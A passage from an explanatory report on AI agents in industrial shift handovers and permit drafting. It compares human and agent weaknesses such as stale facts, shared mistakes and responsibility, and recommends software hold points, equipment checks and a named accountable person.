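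Some frontline workers may be less likely to trust AI too readily. In Tradesafe's survey, 67% of respondents said they would trust a safety policy less if they learned that AI had helped write it. Labelling AI-drafted permits might therefore prompt a fitter to check them more carefully. It could also lead the fitter to ignore a correct instruction, so the label should come with the source and time of each claim in the permit.

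### Whether the gap is in research or in practice

Wilkinson and Lardner argued in 2013 that industry needed to apply the research and guidance on handover it already had, rather than produce more. HSE had published relevant guidance from 1989, sixteen years before Buncefield, and companies had used it to improve their handovers. As an inspector, Wilkinson had also seen that lessons often did not pass between onshore and offshore sites, even within one company.

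Their evidence supports the claim that many sites ignored good advice, but it is weaker support for the claim that no further research was needed, because they also found very little original research on handover.

For AI agents, the argument holds for the software and procedures around the model. Sites already know how to timestamp each observation, limit a permission, lock out a pump and require a second person to sign. Amazon's outdated wiki page was a familiar document-control failure. Writing a formal policy on who is accountable for errors in AI-assisted safety content requires no new science, but only 18% of workers in Tradesafe's survey said their workplace had one.

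No established guidance tells a site how to make an agent reliably act on an update it has read. In STALE, even the best off-the-shelf model usually failed when a request assumed the old fact was still true, and several obvious remedies for diffusion of responsibility in agent teams were unreliable. The effects on people also need more study. HSE plans research in 2026/27 into how cognitive offloading, or leaving mental work to a tool, affects human performance in major hazard industries.

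A site can work around the research gap by not relying on the assistant where it is weak. If the pump controller prevents a locked pump from starting, the fitter's safety doesn't depend on whether the assistant accounts for the lock. Such controls protect against known dangers, but the assistant could still give bad advice about anything they don't cover.

Applying the lessons is also a continuing job. Havtil's *Vår Energi risk assessment and qualification of automated drilling operations* observes that companies don't always change their work processes in step with automation. If an assistant doubled the number of draft permits at the terminal, the terminal would have to give supervisors more time or limit the number of drafts. It would also have to retest each new version of the model or its memory software, since an update can remove a safeguard, as one did when Mem0 lost its step for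 reconciling old and new facts.

### People and agents compared

Industrial safeguards assume human strengths and weaknesses. Some of them carry over to agents unchanged, and others need a different form.

| | People | AI agents | What survives from industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | Attention falls during a long shift. | They don't tire, but a long context can make them less accurate. | Short, well-organised records. Limits on working hours don't carry over. |
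| Routine checks | They skip checks that seem pointless. | Software can run every check every time. A model left to choose may not. | Hold points, enforced by software |
| Cues from the plant | They hear, smell and see things they weren't looking for. | They get only text, images and readings that somebody supplies. | Inspection at the equipment |
| Gaps in procedures | They fill them from local experience. | They may fill them with something plausible but wrong for the site. | Review by someone who knows the equipment |
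| Memory of the last shift | They remember some of what the log left out. | A new session may have only the log. | Structured handover, which matters more |
| Shared mistakes | Colleagues can share one, especially if they hand over to each other. | Copies of one model may all make the same one. | A second check that uses different evidence |
| Responsibility | They can accept it, and be held to it. | They can carry out a task but can't answer for the result. | A named person for every permit |

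The cues operators notice while moving around the plant are the hardest to replace. An operator on the way to tank 12 may hear pump P-101 turning when the log lists it as isolated. No list of checks would include this, because nobody assigned the operator to check the pump. More sensors would help, but somebody has to decide in advance what each one measures. The terminal should therefore keep its walking rounds even if an agent can read every instrument, and make it easy for operators to report something odd even when they don't know what it means.

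Local experience also hides gaps in written procedures, because experienced operators have often made up for them informally. The refining magazine PTQ (2026) reports that the largest category of procedure failure, at 42.7%, is incomplete coverage, where the procedure doesn't deal with the situation the operator meets. An agent that follows the procedure exactly could expose a gap that the crew has worked around for years, so operators should review the procedures with the agent's developers before it starts work.

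Shared mistakes limit how much safety a site can gain by adding more agents. Suppose two reviewers each miss 10 of 100 errors in draft permits. If their mistakes are independent, about one error will get past both. If instead the reviewers are copies of one model, and every copy misses the same five errors because of a misleading note, about five will get past both, and adding ten more copies won't bring that number below five. A different model might help, but not if it reads the same outdated record and has no reason to doubt it. Checking the equipment itself, such as a breaker, adds more than having a third agent review the log.

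One advantage of using copies of the same agent is that a site can run the agent through a thousand simulated shifts before using it, which it could never do with a new operator. If the tests expose a mistake, one correction to the software can reach every copy at once. Any new mistake in the correction will also reach every copy, so the site should try the correction on a simulator first and keep the previous version ready.

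The way shift handovers assign responsibility most clearly needs to change, because an agent can receive the information but not the responsibility. When the night operator goes home at six, the agent can keep the log and watch the readings, but it can't take charge of pump P-101. The handover has to name a person who will, and that person needs enough time to check the pump before the fitter arrives.
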